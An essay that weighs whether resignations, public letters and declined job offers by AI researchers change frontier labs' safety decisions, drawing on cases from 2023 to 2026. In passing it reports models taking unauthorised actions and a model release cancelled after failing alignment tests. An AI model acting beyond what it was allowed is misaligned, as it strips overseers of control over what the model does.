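When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. Investors were also pressing for his return, but a board can't run an AI company without researchers, so the employees' threat was probably decisive. It worked because nearly everyone joined in and had another job to go to. Employees worried about existential risk are seldom in that position. OpenAI's staff were not using their power to slow AI down, and many stood to gain from a planned sale of shares.

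The departures of 2024 had more limited success. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, said when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. That May, Vox revealed that other departing employees had faced the same non-disparagement terms as Kokotajlo. Within about a week, Altman apologised, and the company dropped the terms and released former staff from them. Kokotajlo and others who refused to sign deserve some of the credit, as do the journalist who obtained the documents and the people who objected to the terms.

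Burga (2024) reports in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* that current and former employees of the two companies published a letter in June 2024 warning of the dangers of advanced AI. Among other things, the signatories asked companies not to punish people for raising concerns. It was a real gain when OpenAI stopped restricting what departing employees could say, because people who left later could speak freely. But this change required little of OpenAI, and Leike's complaint about priorities was much harder to satisfy. Two years later, another departing safety leader made nearly the same complaint.

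### The letter, the petition and the autumn departures

When a company changes course after its staff complain, the complaint may have caused the change, or one event may have caused both. These explanations are especially hard to tell apart in 2026, because the Hugging Face incident alarmed employees and executives at about the same time.

In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns, though both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions, which would have been reason enough to pause. The letter more clearly influenced the language of the debate. In September, Amodei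 made "pacing the frontier" the stated goal of his plan and linked the phrase to the letter's website. The signatures may also have reassured executives that slowing down wouldn't drive their researchers away, which a resignation can't do.

Alex Turner protested inside Google DeepMind before he resigned. He had worked on alignment there for more than two years when Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV, he got more than 250 employees to sign a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative, then announced his resignation in July. Google replied that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner said those commitments weren't binding, so he doesn't seem to have got what he asked for. His petition had far fewer signatures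 than the Maven letter, and Google may also have become more willing to disappoint its staff.

Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, announced in September that he had resigned. He said AI could kill everyone and called for coordination to end the "manic race", according to Asianet Newsable. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan the same week, but he did so the day before Chughtai posted, so it was not a response to his post.

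David Robinson quit OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. He told NPR that AI companies need the kind of redundancy found at airports and nuclear power stations, where one tired mechanic's mistake doesn't cause a disaster (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

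OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after it did badly in alignment tests. David Robinson's essay can't have caused the cancellation, because it was published five days later, according to the dates in Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI responded to Robinson by pointing to its work on monitoring and outside evaluation, and said that it holds models back when it needs to. Robinson's earlier work may have achieved more than his exit has so far, since he helped draft the framework OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. He now thinks that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the companies.

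### The reaction to Coxon

Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon didn't expect his resignation to slow the race by itself. He used it to encourage researchers still at the companies to speak up. His thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, ended by asking them whether they should keep their heads down because it's happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

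Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the first post. He wrote that Coxon was right about the danger, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows the reply with 42 million views. Samuel Marks then wrote in his own thread that the more senior an AI developer's employees are, the more concerned they are, and that researchers can only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, not reliably align them. These statements are the effect most clearly due to Coxon, because both men were responding to him. The public also learned more from them than it could have from Coxon alone, since both men lead teams at Anthropic and neither was leaving.

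The first post reached 169 million views within a week. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts that at 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation. Some readers called the post a marketing ploy. The political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned Coxon's standing, saying he was surprised that anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Published accounts put Coxon's time at Anthropic at two to four months, and he had spent most of the previous three years doing similar work at OpenAI. Bremmer's point would be stronger if Coxon's more experienced colleagues had contradicted Coxon. In November, Mowshowitz reported that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, which makes it harder to argue that he acted for money.

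Information can change how frightened people are without changing what they think anyone can do. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, called Coxon's words "scary as hell" and then said a pause was impossible because China wouldn't pause.

Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, he describes the resignation as a criticism of the whole industry, not of Anthropic, but Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly. By agreeing with most of the criticism, Amodei was probably both taking it seriously and making it easier to tolerate.

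Amodei's essay on pacing came out four days after Coxon resigned, but it gave other reasons, and the idea was already spreading. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had called for a coordinated slowdown on the Sunday before the resignation, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, and the employees' letter was older still. Coxon may have made Amodei publish sooner or promise more, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell. He didn't stop the company. By late November, Mowshowitz reports, it had released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and was listing its shares. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with bold stands at substantial cost but also describes some of its choices as deeply disappointing, so someone could find examples to support almost any account of what Coxon achieved.

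### If the worried leave, the unworried remain

The main objection to refusing or resigning is that it leaves the work to people who are less worried. The Swiss experiments support this objection, since people who were more willing to lie were also more willing to take the harmful job. OpenAI's decision to dissolve its superalignment team after senior members left also supports it. Robinson's successor may write a less candid safety report, and the next person to see a disturbing test result may not be troubled by it.

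Whether resignations weaken protest by employees depends on who leaves and how the others react. Suppose 400 employees of a company are worried and each has a 5 per cent chance of objecting publicly in a given year, so that about 20 object. If 20 of the 400 leave at random, the number of objectors stays the same as long as the chance for the remaining 380 rises to 5.3 per cent. A resignation that gets any attention could easily have that effect. But people don't leave at random. If the 20 who leave are the ones who would have objected, 20 colleagues who would have stayed silent have to speak up to keep the number the same, which is much harder to achieve.

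Hirschman came to think that exit could strengthen voice. For decades, departures to the West had weakened opposition in East Germany by removing the people most likely to lead it. But in a 1993 essay he argued that exit and voice worked together in 1989, when tens of thousands of people left through Hungary and many who wanted to stay protested. Hubinger's reply to Coxon is a small example. He already held the view, but a colleague's resignation gave him an occasion to state it to 42 million viewers. One case doesn't show that this usually happens, and few people noticed most of the year's other resignations.

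The objection also assumes that worried people who stay will use their influence. A worried pretraining researcher who never objects to anything helps to build the same model as an unworried one, so when that researcher leaves, the company loses labour but hardly any dissent. A safety evaluator who can delay a launch has more influence to lose, and should be slower to leave. People who stay and speak up also take risks, though it isn't always clear what those risks are. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

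Hirschman argued that people can't escape a public harm by leaving the organisation that causes it, so they may stay to prevent something worse. The worse things get, the more important staying seems. He was writing during the Vietnam War, which several American officials privately opposed without resigning. An AI researcher's belief that "it would be worse without me" can likewise grow stronger with every alarming incident, until no level of danger would make them leave.

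### Declining quietly, declining publicly and resigning

An applicant who declines has no inside position to give up, so the objection about who remains applies only to what they might have done there. Declining quietly deprives the company of some labour, but a recruiter who gets no explanation will probably blame the salary. Giving a reason takes only one more sentence. Amodei already asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and the same method should work on Anthropic. A manager would learn much more from "I would have accepted if you still had a pledge to pause" than from "I've decided to pursue other opportunities".

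Declining publicly could also inform outsiders and encourage other applicants to decline, but a single applicant is unlikely to get much attention. They have seen nothing secret, and readers may suspect that they wanted publicity or never had an offer. A joint statement by fifty people with offers would be harder to dismiss. It would also show the company that it was losing candidates it wanted, and friends of the fifty might find it easier to refuse too.

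People who resign after years inside know more, and they usually give up something that outsiders can see, though how much varies. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* cites Axios's observation that others who quit over safety had typically stayed for years and left with their equity vested. They gave up less money by leaving, though that doesn't make them insincere.

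Even a costly resignation from a large company is weaker evidence than it looks. If one in a thousand employees would quit in public protest each year even at a careful company, a company of 5,300 would have about five such resignations. The public would hear about those five and not about the thousands who stayed. A resignation is stronger evidence to people who already had reason to trust the person's judgement. After Robinson resigned, for example, J. Nathan Matias (2026) called him one of the wisest and most pragmatic people he knew, and wrote that people should take notice when Robinson decides a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside".

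Robinson's knowledge came from years of helping OpenAI launch its models. Someone who joins now to resign with authority later would first have to do the work they object to, and their warning in 2029 or 2030 might come too late to be useful. By then they would also have colleagues they liked and shares about to vest, which could make it harder to leave. An applicant who already shares Robinson's beliefs can tell the recruiter now.
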